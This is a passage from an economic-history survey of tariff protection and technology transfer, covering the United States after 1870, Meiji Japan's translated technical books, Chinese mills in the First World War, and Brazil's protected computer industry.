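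Irwin also estimated what would have happened if Congress had removed a 40 per cent tariff on manufactures in 1869. Imports would have doubled and displaced about 24 per cent of factory workers, or 4 per cent of the labour force. If they had all moved into farming, where productivity was growing more slowly, the economy in 1913 would have been only 0.8 per cent smaller. But the calculation assumes that productivity in the remaining factories would have grown at the same rate without the tariff. Supporters of infant-industry protection think the tariff raised that rate, and testing their claim requires evidence from within industries.

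### What tariffs did to productivity

Klein and Meissner digitised about 8,300 tariff entries from official trade records and matched them to the censuses of manufactures from 1870 to 1909, which cover more than 80 industries in up to 48 states and territories. Their equation is

ln y(k,s,t) = β ln(1 + T(k,t−10)) + μ(k,s) + δ(t) + ε(k,s,t)

where y is value added per worker in industry k, state s and year t. Value added is the value of output minus the cost of materials. T is the industry's average tariff rate ten years earlier. The other terms work as in Juhász's equation for France, with μ(k,s) absorbing whatever stayed the same about an industry in a particular state.

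A simple comparison puts β at −0.34, so productivity was slightly lower where tariffs were higher. But if productive industries were also good at lobbying for tariffs, the comparison would hide some of the harm. Klein and Meissner therefore used tariff changes that lobbyists had not caused. These arose because Congress set some duties as a percentage of the price and others as a fixed sum per pound or yard. For example, a duty of 50 cents a pound on cloth is a rate of 25 per cent when the foreign price is $2 a pound. If the price falls to $1, the rate rises to 50 per cent without any vote in Congress, while the rate on goods with a percentage duty stays the same.

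For each product, they multiplied the one-year percentage fall in the foreign price by the share of duty revenue that came from fixed duties. They used this to predict the change in the product's tariff rate, then averaged the predictions within each industry. This average is an instrument, a variable that isolates the part of the tariff that politics did not determine. It predicts tariffs reasonably well, with a test statistic of about 15, above the usual minimum of 10.

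With the instrument, β is −4.41, which implies about 55 per cent more value added per worker if the average tariff were cut from 31 to 18.5 per cent. The margin of error is very wide, from roughly 5 to 130 per cent. The same estimates imply that this cut would have eliminated more than four-fifths of a typical industry's jobs, which is hard to believe. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

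There are two further reasons for caution. First, a fall in the foreign price raises the rate of a fixed duty but also makes imports cheaper, and the main equation has no separate term for this second effect. If cheap imports weakened American firms for years, some of the damage would look like an effect of the tariff. Second, industries with high tariffs on their own goods tended to face high tariffs on their materials. When Klein and Meissner included both tariffs, both estimates were negative but neither was clearly different from zero, so part of the harm may have come from expensive materials.

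The other results suggest how productivity fell. Because the estimates are in logarithms, subtracting the effect on employment from the effect on value added gives the effect on value added per worker: 13.19 − 17.60 = −4.41. Protected industries produced more, but their workforce grew faster than their output. The rise in output is clear for value added but weaker for gross output, where the main estimate could be zero. The number of establishments rose about as much as employment, and the average establishment became smaller. Klein and Meissner conclude that tariffs probably drew in small, inefficient firms that foreign competition would have kept out. Census averages cannot show whether the older firms also became less efficient.

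This pattern did not hold in food and tobacco, where a few companies dominated some trades. In these industries, higher tariffs were associated with fewer establishments and workers, as one would expect if protected monopolists restricted output to keep prices up.

The result most favourable to protection is for about two dozen newer industries, including electrical equipment, machinery, bicycles, rubber and dyes, where β is positive, at 14.3. Cutting their average tariff from 18 to 13.5 per cent would go with a fall of more than 40 per cent in value added per worker. The instrument is weak for this group, with a test statistic of only 5, although a test designed for weak instruments still rejects an effect of zero. But the simple comparison for the same industries is negative, and so are the separate estimates for chemicals and petroleum and for transport equipment, two broader groups that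 include many of the newer industries. American car makers had a tariff of about 45 per cent, which the historian James Foreman-Peck lists among the reasons their engineers were still working on problems that Europeans had solved. Even if the positive estimate is right, it applies to industries that made only 6 to 8 per cent of manufacturing output.

### Steel rails

Even if tariffs lowered productivity on average, some young industries could still have been worth protecting, and steel rails are one of the best candidates. Around 1880 the duty on rails was close to 100 per cent of the import price. American rails later became cheaper than British ones. The industry survived the removal of the duty and began to export, so it passed Mill's test.

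*Infant Industry Protection in the Steel Rail Industry* (Head, 1994) applies Bastable's test by estimating how demand responded to price and how costs fell with experience, then simulating the industry under free trade. In the simulation, American firms do not start making rails until shortly before the First World War. Head found that the tariff made rail users worse off in both the short and the long run, but that the country as a whole gained slightly, so steel rails narrowly pass the test.

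This verdict rests on the same assumption as Melitz's model, that knowledge spreads at home but not across borders. *Did Late-Nineteenth-Century U.S. Tariffs Promote Infant Industries?* (Irwin 2000), a study of the tinplate industry, points out that many skilled British workers were emigrating to America. British iron officials who visited in 1901 reported that many heads of the American industry had trained in British works. If American firms could learn from Britain this way, they would probably have started making rails earlier under free trade, and the tariff would have achieved less. Since the estimated gain was small, a modest change could turn it into a loss.

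### Tinplate

Tinplate is thin iron or steel sheet coated with tin, used for food cans and oil drums. The United States had almost no tinplate industry before William McKinley's tariffs. According to Woods and Wong (2025), in *President McKinley implemented steep tariffs to protect industry. Did they work?*, the tariffs are often said to have saved the industry, and President Trump has spoken fondly of McKinley. An 1864 law put a duty of more than 50 per cent on tinplate, but the Treasury Secretary decided that a clerk had misplaced a comma, and the rate became 15 per cent. Three American firms opened in the early 1870s, and all had closed by 1877. Nearly all the country's tinplate came from Wales.

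McKinley was then a congressman for the part of Ohio where some tinplate firms had tried to start. His 1890 tariff raised the duty on tinplate from about 30 to more than 70 per cent, after the House approved the clause by 150 votes to 149. The duty was to end in 1897 unless American output had by then reached a third of imports, which it easily did. By 1899 American firms had almost 90 per cent of the home market. By about 1910 they were selling more cheaply than the British, and the country was a net exporter of tinplate.

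Irwin found that learning had little to do with this apparent success. He estimated that doubling cumulative output lowered costs by only about 2 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the earlier worked example. Firms could import Welsh machinery and hire Welsh workers to run it, and some Welsh manufacturers moved whole plants to America. The first company to enter after 1890 had agreed, in return for a senator's vote, to let future competitors inspect its mills.

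Iron made up about two-thirds of the value of tinplate, and its price had held the industry back. In the 1880s American iron bars cost about 70 per cent more than British ones, largely because of the tariff on iron. McKinley's tariff on tinplate compensated for the iron tariff, which had made tinplate unprofitable to produce in America.

Irwin's counterfactual uses a statistical model to predict whether American firms would make tinplate in a given year, based on the tariff, the extra cost of American iron, the profit margin in Britain and the size of the American market. The model correctly classifies nearly 96 per cent of the years from 1869 to 1913. It predicts that without the McKinley increase, the industry would have become established about ten years later, once American iron prices had fallen to British levels. With no tinplate duty, it would have done so around 1908. If Americans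 had been able to buy iron at British prices, the country could have had a tinplate industry for most of the late nineteenth century.

He then added up producers' profits, buyers' losses and the change in customs revenue from 1891 to 1900, and discounted them to 1891. The net loss was between $10 million and $30 million, depending on the discount rate and on what British tinplate would otherwise have cost. Tinplate therefore passes Mill's test but fails Bastable's. On one set of price assumptions the loss was shrinking by 1900, so the end date matters. Irwin ended the calculation in 1900 because his model suggests that the industry would have existed by about then without the tariff.

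Researchers still disagree about whether cheap imported iron would have destroyed the American iron industry. Irwin (2000), in *Could the U.S. Iron Industry Have Survived Free Trade After the Civil War?*, estimated how readily buyers would switch between American and imported pig iron, the raw metal used to make steel, and concluded that much of the industry would have survived. *Tariffs and the Expansion of the American Pig Iron Industry, 1870-1940* treats American and imported pig iron as close substitutes, allows for learning, and finds that free trade would have wiped out American producers by 1881. Even if this second finding is right, tariffs helped iron makers at the expense of industries that used iron.

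### Canada and the cross-country evidence

Tariffs seem to have worked better in Canada. The National Policy of 1879 raised them for several manufacturing industries, and Harris, Keay and Lewis (2015), in *Protecting infant industries*, found that tariffs on certain young industries promoted productivity growth. In their model, keeping out imports gives each Canadian firm a larger market. Firms then produce more at a lower unit cost, and prices fall because new firms also enter. Klein and Meissner found the opposite for the size of American establishments. The results may differ because the United States already had a market big enough for efficient factories, while Canada did not. Bastable's test would also require comparing the productivity gains with what Canadian buyers paid in the meantime.

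Comparisons between countries are also more favourable to protection. Several studies have found that countries with higher tariffs grew faster before 1914, and Irwin accepts that the correlation exists. In 2011, Sibylle Lehmann and Kevin O'Rourke improved on the early work by separating industrial tariffs from farm tariffs. The two should have different effects, since a duty on grain tends to keep people in agriculture. They found that industrial tariffs were associated with faster growth in income per head.

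The link between tariffs and growth could still be partly a matter of timing. Moritz Schularick and Solomos Solomou, whose 2011 study Klein and Meissner discuss, found that it was strongest in the 1880s. Falling prices during the slump of the 1870s had raised fixed duties as a percentage of import prices, and governments such as Germany's had responded to the slump with new tariffs. Countries therefore had high tariffs just as their economies were about to recover. Another study in Klein and Meissner's review, by Antonio Tena-Junguito, found that tariffs went with faster productivity growth in richer countries and slower growth in poorer ones, which fits poorly with the view that poor countries have the most to gain from protection.

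### Why both findings can be true

Protection can raise a country's average productivity while lowering productivity in the industries it protects. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, with 20 in factories producing 100 each and 80 on farms producing 50 each. Average output per worker is 60. If a tariff moves ten farm workers into new, less productive factories, and average output per factory worker falls to 95, the national average still rises to 63.5. It would fall only if output per factory worker dropped below about 83. A comparison between industries would therefore show a fall from 100 to 95, while a comparison between countries would show a rise from 60 to 63.5.

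Like Juhász's comparison of French departments, Klein and Meissner's method cannot detect nationwide effects such as the second one. But their finding that protected industries took on more workers fits the example. They also cite a simulation by Yeo Joon Yoon that fits it, in which tariffs raised American manufacturing output by more than 20 per cent but had almost no effect on its productivity.

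The United States probably gained only modestly from moving workers from farms into factories. Irwin estimates that if the 4 per cent of workers whose factory jobs depended on the tariff had been farming instead, American output per worker in 1870 would have been 88 per cent of Britain's rather than 92 per cent. A steady tariff also produces this gain only once, whereas the cross-country studies found faster growth over many years. If tariffs caused that faster growth, most of it must have come from something other than moving workers, such as learning in young industries. The evidence for such learning is better for Canada than for the United States.

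## Meiji Japan: learning from abroad with little tariff protection, 1858–1914

Japan became an exporter of manufactured goods while treaties prevented it from protecting its industries with tariffs. It signed trade treaties with the United States and four European powers in 1858, and a convention of 1866 cut most import duties to about 5 per cent. Revised treaties gave Japan some control over its tariffs from 1899, and it regained full control in 1911. Meanwhile, its government spent heavily on acquiring foreign know-how. Japan therefore had knowledge transfer with little tariff protection, whereas American industry had high tariffs and skilled immigrants at the same time, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

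From 1868, when a new government took power in the name of the Meiji emperor, until 1883, manufactures made up about a quarter of Japan's exports, with no upward trend. The share then rose for 13 years to around 60 per cent, where it stayed until the Second World War. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) reports these figures and finds no similar change in any other economy it examines. It argues that Japanese firms industrialised when they did because the state had made Western technical knowledge available in Japanese.

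### What the government paid for

American warships arrived in 1853, and the old government, the Tokugawa shogunate, almost immediately set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to produce English–Japanese dictionaries. A French reader could guess what "telegraph" meant, because French also builds technical terms from Greek and Latin. Japanese had no word for it, and two translators might invent different ones. Government translators solved this by combining Chinese characters that literate Japanese already knew, so a telegraph became *denshin*, or "electric message". The Institute published a pocket dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. Japanese gained about 100 new words a year before the 1860s and more than 1,000 a year after the second dictionary.

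Japan's first cotton-spinning mill was founded without such help. Its founder, Ishikawa Masatatsu, was technical adviser to a regional lord who owned an English book on spinning. Ishikawa could read Dutch but not English, so the lord sent the book to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after Ishikawa took the post.

Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a rival could paraphrase the result and sell it. This is Sidgwick's problem of the pioneer and the imitators. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the people they could identify who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 had worked for the government. Japanese translators had translated only 8 Western technical books in the more than three centuries up to 1860, but the total had reached 608 by 1900.

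The government also paid for tacit knowledge. It hired about 2,400 foreigners, for an average of four years each, and they spent more than half of their time teaching or working for ministries that were building railways, telegraphs and other public works. One purchasing agent said that Japan needed "a live machine", meaning an instructor, as well as machinery. Foreign staff accounted for about 2 per cent of government spending in 1876, and study abroad for up to 0.2 per cent a year in the 1870s. Henry Dyer, a young Scot, ran the new Imperial College of Engineering, where students worked from British manuals and spent long periods in mines and companies. In 1872 the state opened a model silk mill at Tomioka with French machinery and instructors, and women who trained there later taught at other mills.

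A land tax introduced in 1873 made this affordable. By 1884 Japan was raising about eight times as much tax per head as China. Japan spent 11 per cent of its budget on education in 1880, and matching that spending would have used up nearly all of the Chinese government's revenue.

### Books, patents and exports

Juhász and colleagues assessed how unusual the translation effort was by counting books on technology, industry, commerce and agriculture in library catalogues covering 33 languages. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and just 71 books were in Arabic. Japan's national library has 706 technical books in Japanese from before the end of 1880, half as many as existed in Spanish in 1870. The figure for 1890 is 2,823, more than any European language except English and French had in 1870. These title counts don't measure how many people read the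 books or how good the translations were.

The next step was to measure how much each industry could learn from British technology. The researchers took 460 English-language manuals, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century, and compared their vocabulary with summaries of all British patents from 1780 to 1852. The relevance score for industry k is

R(k) = Σ P(j)M(k,j) / [√ΣP(j)² × √ΣM(k,j)²]

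where P(j) is the weight of word j in the patents, M(k,j) is its weight in the industry's manuals, and the sums run over all words. The score is 0 if the two share no vocabulary and 1 if they use words in the same proportions. Suppose there are only two words, "spindle" and "hearth", with weights of 3 and 1 in the patents. A yarn manual with weights of 4 and 1 scores 0.997, while a charcoal manual with weights of 0 and 5 scores 0.32. With a full vocabulary the scores are much lower. Textile yarn came top at 0.146, and charcoal was near the bottom at 0.007.

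The score uses nothing written in Japanese. A score based on the number of translations for each industry might only have shown that officials translated books for industries they expected to do well.

The main comparison covers 93 industries in 37 regions, some of them colonies or groups of countries, from the early 1880s to 1905 or 1910. In its simplest form the equation is

g(i,k) = α(i) + βR(k)J(i) + γR(k)[1 − J(i)] + ε(i,k)

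where g is the yearly export growth of industry k in region i, J is 1 for Japan and 0 elsewhere, and α(i) absorbs whatever affected all of a region's industries equally. R is measured in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a typical distance from the average. For Japan, β is 0.121. An industry one standard deviation more relevant to British patents had export growth about 12 percentage points a year faster, with a margin of error from roughly 6 to 19. For other regions the estimate is −3 points, so the industries with most to learn from Britain tended to fall behind.

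Juhász and colleagues report that regions speaking one of the four best-supplied languages (English, French, German and Italian) resembled Japan, but this is true only in comparison with the remaining regions. In regions without many technical books, higher relevance was associated with export growth 7.0 points slower. The association is 7.8 points more positive in regions speaking the four languages, which leaves a net effect of less than 1 point, against 12 in Japan. The researchers explain the gap by saying that Japan started later and had more to learn. This is plausible, but it means that the positive pattern is essentially confined to Japan.

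The result for Japan holds up under many changes to the method. The estimate is 11.1 points without textile industries and 12.4 among manufacturing industries alone, and it hardly changes with later British patents or American ones. It also does not depend on sales to Asia, Japan's main market for manufactures.

### How large was the effect?

The timing is the best evidence that written knowledge mattered. The study's *Online Appendix* gives estimates for Japanese exports from 1875 to several later years.

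| Growth from 1875 to | Extra yearly growth for one standard deviation more relevance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1880 | −10.4 |
| 1885 | −2.7 |
| 1890 | 1.1 |
| 1895 | 2.8 |
| 1900 | 2.2 |
| 1905 | 2.0 |
| 1910 | 1.4 |

At first, the most relevant industries grew more slowly in Japan, as they did in other poor regions. The relationship between relevance and growth turned positive around 1890 and was clearly different from zero by 1895. That was 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the change of government, but soon after the surge in technical books.

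These estimates are also far smaller than 12 points, and the difference compounds. Growth of 12 per cent a year for 25 years multiplies exports by 17, while 1.4 per cent a year for 35 years multiplies them by 1.6. The bad start before 1880 explains only part of the gap, since taking it out of the figures for 1875 to 1910 leaves an advantage of about 3 points a year.

The way the study measures growth probably explains much of the rest. In the main sample, the average Japanese industry's exports shrank by 5 per cent a year while the median industry's grew by 4 per cent, so a few industries must have done extremely badly. The yearly growth formula counts exports that fall to zero as falling by 100 per cent a year, however long the decline took. A few industries with low relevance scores whose exports fell to zero could therefore raise the estimate considerably. The direction and timing of the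 effect are much better supported than the 12-point estimate.

The estimate for productivity is 1.2 percentage points a year per standard deviation. Over 30 years this would raise one industry's productivity by about 40 per cent relative to another's, which is easier to believe. But Juhász and colleagues inferred productivity from trade rather than measuring it in factories. In their model, a country exports more of the goods it makes relatively efficiently. The estimate is therefore a useful way to express the export result in terms of productivity, but it adds little independent evidence.

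### What else changed in the 1880s

School attendance rose almost as suddenly as the number of books. Between 1879 and 1890, the share of boys enrolled in elementary school rose from 58 to 91 per cent, and that of girls from 23 to 72 per cent. The national curriculum gave at least 40 per cent of class time to scientific subjects. Factories using British methods may have gained more than other factories from workers and foremen who could read and calculate. Juhász and colleagues reasonably treat schooling as part of what made the books useful, but this means their estimates reflect the combined effect of books and schools.

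Japan also founded a central bank in 1882 and adopted a constitution in 1889. Research on the prices of Japanese government bonds found that investors did not respond to most such reforms. This is weak evidence about how the reforms affected industry, since bond prices mainly reflect whether investors expect a government to repay its debts.

Japan's currency may have provided some protection that the treaties did not forbid. From the mid-1880s until 1897 it was tied to silver, which was losing value against gold. Imports from gold-standard countries became more expensive in Japan, and Japanese goods became cheaper in those countries, much as if the government had combined a tariff with an export subsidy. But China also used silver, and its exports did not change in the same way.

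Some of Japan's industrial policy was much more direct. Juhász and Steinwender report that the state owned cotton mills and shipyards with the latest British machinery, financed exporters, and generously subsidised shipbuilding and new shipping lines to Europe and North America. Cheaper shipping must have helped exporters, though nobody has measured by how much. Studies of subsidised firms have not found large benefits, according to Juhász and colleagues, and some studies found Meiji policies counterproductive. Most of the small cotton mills that the government sponsored around 1880 did badly. Other mills copied the much larger Osaka Spinning Company, which private investors opened in 1883. Its chief engineer, Yamanobe Takeo, had learned the trade by working in a Lancashire mill.

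Yamanobe's career points to the hardest problem in interpreting the study. The relevance score identifies industries in which Britain had invented a great deal. British machines, British engineers and Japanese students returning from Britain were useful in the same industries as the translated manuals, so a high score can't separate their effects. Only the timing is evidence for the books in particular. The government had carried out most of its early reforms and done its heaviest hiring of foreigners by 1875, whereas the number of books quadrupled in the 1880s. But training people also takes time, and the Imperial College of Engineering produced its first graduates in 1879, so its engineers were gaining experience in the same years that the books multiplied.

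Research on Japanese cotton mills in the 1890s found that those with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive and more profitable, though better mills may have found it easier to attract engineers. The study strongly supports the claim that knowledge transfer drove Japan's early industrialisation. It gives less support to the claim that written knowledge was the decisive part, because the engineers had learned from practice as well as from manuals.

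### Necessary but not sufficient

Juhász and colleagues conclude that easy access to technical knowledge, usually through books in people's own language, was necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. Their main evidence for the second point is China, which published technical books rapidly for decades after 1949 before sustained growth began.

British India is their main historical case for the other half of the claim. It had modern cotton mills from the 1850s, well before Japan, but almost no technical books in Hindi, Urdu or Tamil. Only 0.14 per cent of Indians could read English in 1891. The *Online Appendix* estimates that for every Indian who could read a technical manual in English, more than 40 Japanese could read one in Japanese. It quotes a history of the Indian industry describing how English technicians struggled to communicate with workers and often with mill owners.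 By the 1930s India was the largest market for Japanese cotton cloth, despite a protective tariff.

Russia also had few technical books in its own language, and its cotton industry grew behind high tariffs and sold mainly at home. By one estimate, Russian textile workers who had moved to New England were 54 per cent as productive as English textile workers. Historians disagree about how well Russian industry as a whole performed, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion from the Russian case.

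"Necessary" is a strong word for this evidence. India was a colony without control over its own policy, and it differed from Japan in many ways besides its supply of technical books. Before 1914, Japan was also the only country in the study to go from very few technical books to a great many within a few years. China and South Korea expanded technical publishing quickly after 1950, but the study did not test whether the industries with most to learn then grew faster, so the timing in Japan has not been checked against a second case.

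### Chinese cotton mills in the First World War

Before the war, treaties kept tariffs low in China, as in Japan, and mills in both countries could buy British machinery. Yet estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark, cited by Juhász and colleagues, put output per unit of capital in 1910 at 96 to 98 per cent of the British level in Japanese mills, but only 66 to 79 per cent in Chinese ones. Differences in skills, schooling and management are more likely to explain this gap than tariffs or access to machines.

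China's government also tried to import know-how. Between 1861 and 1894 it invested in modern arsenals and other military industry as part of the Self-Strengthening Movement. Bo, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Military Investment and the Rise of Industrial Clusters*, found that this investment led to new civilian firms only after the government relaxed its restrictions on private business.

The war then gave Chinese mills the protection that the treaties had denied them. British exports to China fell by about half in many sectors, according to Frölich (2014), in *Wartime and Post-war Economies (China)*. If lack of protection had been the main obstacle, new mills should have appeared quickly where British cloth and yarn had sold best.

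Liu (2019), in *The Effects of World War I on the Chinese Textile Industry*, used data on transport links to work out how exposed each county had been to foreign trade, and compared the entry of textile firms before, during and after the war. More exposed counties gained more firms, but only after the war ended. Liu attributes this delay to the war's interruption of machinery imports as well as textile imports. Freight rates rose as much as 25-fold, and British machine makers exported less. Unlike French spinners under Napoleon, Chinese mills could not turn to local workshops, because spinning machinery had become too sophisticated to copy.

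Machinery was probably not the only reason for the delay, because the war only partly protected Chinese producers from foreign competition. Japanese companies moved into the markets that Europeans had left, and Japan doubled its share of Chinese imports to almost 30 per cent. China's silver currency also more than doubled in value against the dollar and the pound between 1914 and 1919, which made foreign goods cheaper.

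Chinese industry grew during the war. Frölich reports average growth of 13.8 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920, and cites research that dates an upsurge in cotton and flour milling from about 1916. This is compatible with Liu's result, which concerns new firms and differences between counties. Existing mills could run their machines for longer and charge higher prices, and a comparison between counties would not capture growth common to all of them.

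Some of the protection remained when machinery became available again after the war. European competitors were slow to recover until about 1920. Then the silver currency lost half its value by the end of 1921, which doubled the price of imports. Because the post-war boom combined protection with access to technology, it can't show whether the machines would have been enough without protection. Liu found that local access to finance also helped.

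### Comparing the two countries

Chinese mills lacked equipment during the war. Some already had experienced workers and managers, although the Chinese case is often summarised as protection without knowledge. A tariff would not have supplied the equipment, and a tariff on machinery would have made it more expensive, as American manufacturers found. Japan's low duties helped by keeping foreign machines and materials cheap.

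The experience of the two countries is good evidence that access to technology came first. Japanese firms learned to export with almost no tariff protection, while Chinese entrepreneurs could do little with wartime protection until they could buy machines. But the counties where the war had cut imports most did eventually gain more firms, so protection seems to have helped once the technology was available. Because Japan could not have chosen high tariffs before 1899, its success doesn't show whether they would have sped up or slowed its industrialisation.

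Japan's early success was also concentrated in industries that suited a poor country. Cotton spinning needed many low-wage workers and used machines that British firms were glad to sell. Making those machines was much harder. In 1909 technicians from the spinning industry helped develop a power loom designed by the inventor Sakichi Toyoda, but the *Online Appendix* notes that as late as 1910 Japanese industry could not make interchangeable parts, which American factories had been using for decades. The government built its own steelworks at Yawata, which opened in 1901, and after 1911 it was free to add tariffs on steel.

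## Import substitution in Latin America, India and Turkey, 1945–1990

After the Second World War, most poorer countries were free to protect their industries, unlike Meiji Japan, and many did so heavily. Under this policy, called import substitution, protected domestic industries made goods to replace imports and sold them mainly at home. Brazil and Mexico grew quickly under it for three decades, although it is now the standard example of failed protection. Its best-known advocate foresaw several of its problems.

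### The reasoning of Prebisch and his contemporaries

Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who led the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America in the 1950s, had started out as a free trader. In the early 1930s world trade collapsed, and the prices of Latin America's exports fell sharply compared with those of its imports. Prebisch recalled that the Depression "converted" him to protectionism, according to an article from WITA, a Washington trade association.

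In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, Prebisch (1950) accepted the logic of the usual case for specialisation. But that case depended on all countries sharing the gains from higher productivity, through lower prices for buyers or higher incomes for producers, and Prebisch thought that the rich countries kept most of the gains. Love (2005), in *Rise and Decline of Economic Structuralism in Latin America*, summarises his argument that strong unions and a lack of competition kept the prices of manufactures high, while sellers of food and raw materials had to compete. Poor countries would therefore have to export more and more to buy the same machines.

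Prebisch also expected demand for manufactures to grow faster than demand for raw materials. Suppose world income grows by 4 per cent a year, and each 1 per cent of growth raises demand for a country's coffee by 0.5 per cent. The country's exports then grow by 2 per cent a year. If its demand for imports rises by 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent its own economy grows, the economy can grow by only about 1.3 per cent a year (2 / 1.5) before the country has to borrow to pay for imports. If it made more goods at home, so that import demand rose by only 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth, it could grow by 4 per cent a year.

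*The Rise and Fall of Import Substitution* (Irwin, 2020) explains that the original aim of import substitution was to change what countries imported. Dollars were scarce after the war, and Prebisch wanted to spend them on machinery instead of consumer goods. He insisted that exports had to keep growing to pay for the machinery. He also warned in 1950 that neighbouring countries were starting the same industries, which made each industry less efficient.

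Other leading development economists disagreed about the policy. W. Arthur Lewis argued that a government could justify protecting factories, perhaps for 20 years, where farms had more workers than they needed. Gunnar Myrdal supported import restrictions but preferred tariffs to quotas, because officials who hand out import permits attract bribes. Ragnar Nurkse objected that keeping out imports does not create the savings that investment requires. He added that if a government banned luxury imports, investors would build factories to make luxuries. Albert Hirschman thought that imports encouraged industry and that countries were harming themselves by restricting them too severely.

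The argument had obvious political appeal in newly independent states such as India, because it explained their poverty as a result of the colonial pattern of exporting raw materials and importing manufactures. Many governments had first restricted imports as an emergency measure when they ran short of foreign currency, rather than on economists' advice, and the protected firms then lobbied to keep the restrictions. Prebisch later acknowledged that he had supplied a theoretical justification for what the large Latin American countries were already doing.

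### Tariffs, licences and exchange rates

Governments combined tariffs with import licences, which let officials decide who could import what. Many also used multiple exchange rates. If the central bank sells dollars at 10 pesos to importers of machinery and at 20 to importers of cosmetics, the effect is like a 100 per cent tariff on cosmetics. Local-content rules made manufacturers buy parts from domestic suppliers. India required licences to open or expand many factories as well as to import. Turkey banned imports of a product once a local firm began to make it, so any firm could get protection by starting production.

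Licensing also affected which firms did well. In *Microeconomic Effects of the Trade Regime*, a study of Turkey, Krueger (1974) predicted that the rules for obtaining import licences would lead to differences in efficiency between firms. An efficient firm without a licence for its materials could lose out to a less efficient one that had the licence.

In the 1960s economists began to calculate effective protection, the percentage by which trade barriers raise an industry's value added, because tariff rates alone did not show how much protection an industry had. Suppose a radio sells for 100 abroad and contains parts worth 60, so assembly adds 40. A 30 per cent tariff on radios, with none on parts, lets a domestic assembler charge 130, which raises value added to 70. The effective rate is 75 per cent (30/40). In real industries, economists found high effective rates that varied widely for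 no apparent economic reason. Ronald Soligo and Joseph Stern calculated in 1965 that many Pakistani industries had negative value added at world prices, meaning their materials were worth more than the goods they made from them.

These policies also discouraged exports. Exporters had to pay more for protected materials, and many governments kept their currencies overvalued. If a dollar is worth 15 pesos but the government pays exporters only 10 for it, they lose a third of their earnings. The new industries also needed imported parts and machinery, so the policies often failed to save foreign currency.

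### Three decades of growth

Even so, Brazil's economy grew by about 7 per cent a year between 1950 and 1980, and Mexico's by more than 6 per cent. Both countries built large steel, car and chemical industries. Some firms learned a great deal, including the Brazilian steel company in Westphal's case studies.

Part of the growth probably came from moving people into factories, the same one-off gain that American tariffs may have produced. Prebisch noted in 1950 that many of the new industrial workers had come from farming or poorly paid personal services.

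The growth rates don't show what the policy added, because world trade was also booming in these years. Lewis wrote in 1980 that he and his colleagues had built their theories for a world of stagnant trade, when trade was growing by 9 per cent a year. Prebisch concluded in 1964 that import substitution had certainly raised incomes, but by much less than if governments had combined it with industrial exports. By then he was complaining of tariffs above 500 per cent and of industries growing up in "watertight compartments". He wanted a Latin American common market to give these industries more customers and more competition, but he never called for a general opening to imports.

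### Brazil's reserved computer market

Brazil's military government began to protect domestic computer makers in 1977. It wanted technological independence as well as local production, so it kept foreign companies out almost completely. IBM and Burroughs could make mainframes in Brazil but not microcomputers, the small machines that became the personal computer. The government gradually extended protection to many other data-processing devices and their parts.

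Brazilian firms entered the microcomputer market by taking apart American computers and copying them, including Apple machines and the IBM PC. Ten companies made about 80 per cent of legal sales. Production rose from about 600 microcomputers in 1980 to 183,000 in 1986, and manufacturers kept up with changes in design. In 1985, 94 per cent of the machines they made used 8-bit processors, but by 1989 more than 80 per cent used the newer 16-bit ones. Almost all of these machines went to large companies and public bodies, which could not easily evade the rules. Small buyers turned to smugglers, who by one estimate supplied 65 per cent of the whole market by 1991.

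Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, compared these machines with American ones. They collected about 2,500 prices for 513 Brazilian models from newspaper lists published between 1984 and 1992. A simple average would have been misleading, because computers were improving all the time, so they estimated

ln P(i,t) = α + Σ β(k)X(i,k) + λ(a) + δ(t) + ε(i,t)

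where P is the price of model i in quarter t, the X terms are features such as memory and disk size, λ(a) allows for the model's age, and ε is the unexplained remainder. For memory, β is 0.361, so doubling it went with a price about 28 per cent higher. The term δ(t) shows how the price of an unchanged machine moved over time.

The quality-adjusted dollar price of Brazilian microcomputers fell by 4.6 per cent a quarter from 1984 to 1990, so the industry was improving. But American prices were also falling, and Luzio and Greenstein (1995) conclude that Brazil's industry advanced more slowly than its potential competitors. The price and performance available to Brazilian buyers were typically three to five years behind the best elsewhere.

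### What buyers paid

To estimate the cost to buyers, Luzio and Greenstein in effect used the formula

loss = kS(1 + εk/2)

where S is legal sales, k is how much cheaper an equivalent American machine was, as a share of the Brazilian price, and ε here is how strongly demand responds to price, which they took to be 1.5. In 1986 sales were $746 million and k was 0.303. Buyers therefore overpaid by about $226 million for the computers they bought, and lost another $51 million because high prices led them to buy fewer. The table shows the working paper's figures for each year, with its price ratios turned into percentage gaps.

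| Year | Legal sales ($ million) | Brazilian price above American price | Buyers' loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 127 | 87% | 80 |
| 1985 | 384 | 58% | 179 |
| 1986 | 746 | 43% | 277 |
| 1987 | 644 | 18% | 112 |
| 1988 | 279 | 27% | 68 |

The total is $716 million, or 33 per cent of spending on legal machines. The published article lowers the share to nearly 20 per cent, which is the better figure. The working paper's results are also hard to reconcile. The table shows Brazil closing the gap, but the paper also reports that the lag grew from about four years in 1985 to more than five in 1990. If American prices were falling by 20 per cent a year, a price gap of 27 per cent would mean a lag of only about one year. Official exchange rates, which the government froze for part of the period, may explain some of the discrepancy. Legal machines clearly cost more than American ones,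 but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The loss to buyers was larger than the loss to Brazil as a whole, because some of the money became profit for Brazilian firms. Luzio and Greenstein could not measure those profits. Their estimate also leaves out the harm to businesses that used outdated computers, which would add to the loss.

### Why Brazil dropped the policy

By the late 1980s the policy had little popular support in Brazil. Exporters such as car makers needed computer-controlled machine tools, and the rules were holding them back. Fernando Collor promised in his presidential campaign to remove the protection by the end of 1992, and began doing so when he took office in 1990. Buyers ordered fewer Brazilian machines because they expected imports to become easier to get. Several manufacturers quickly declined steeply, and the survivors cut prices and closed inefficient product lines.

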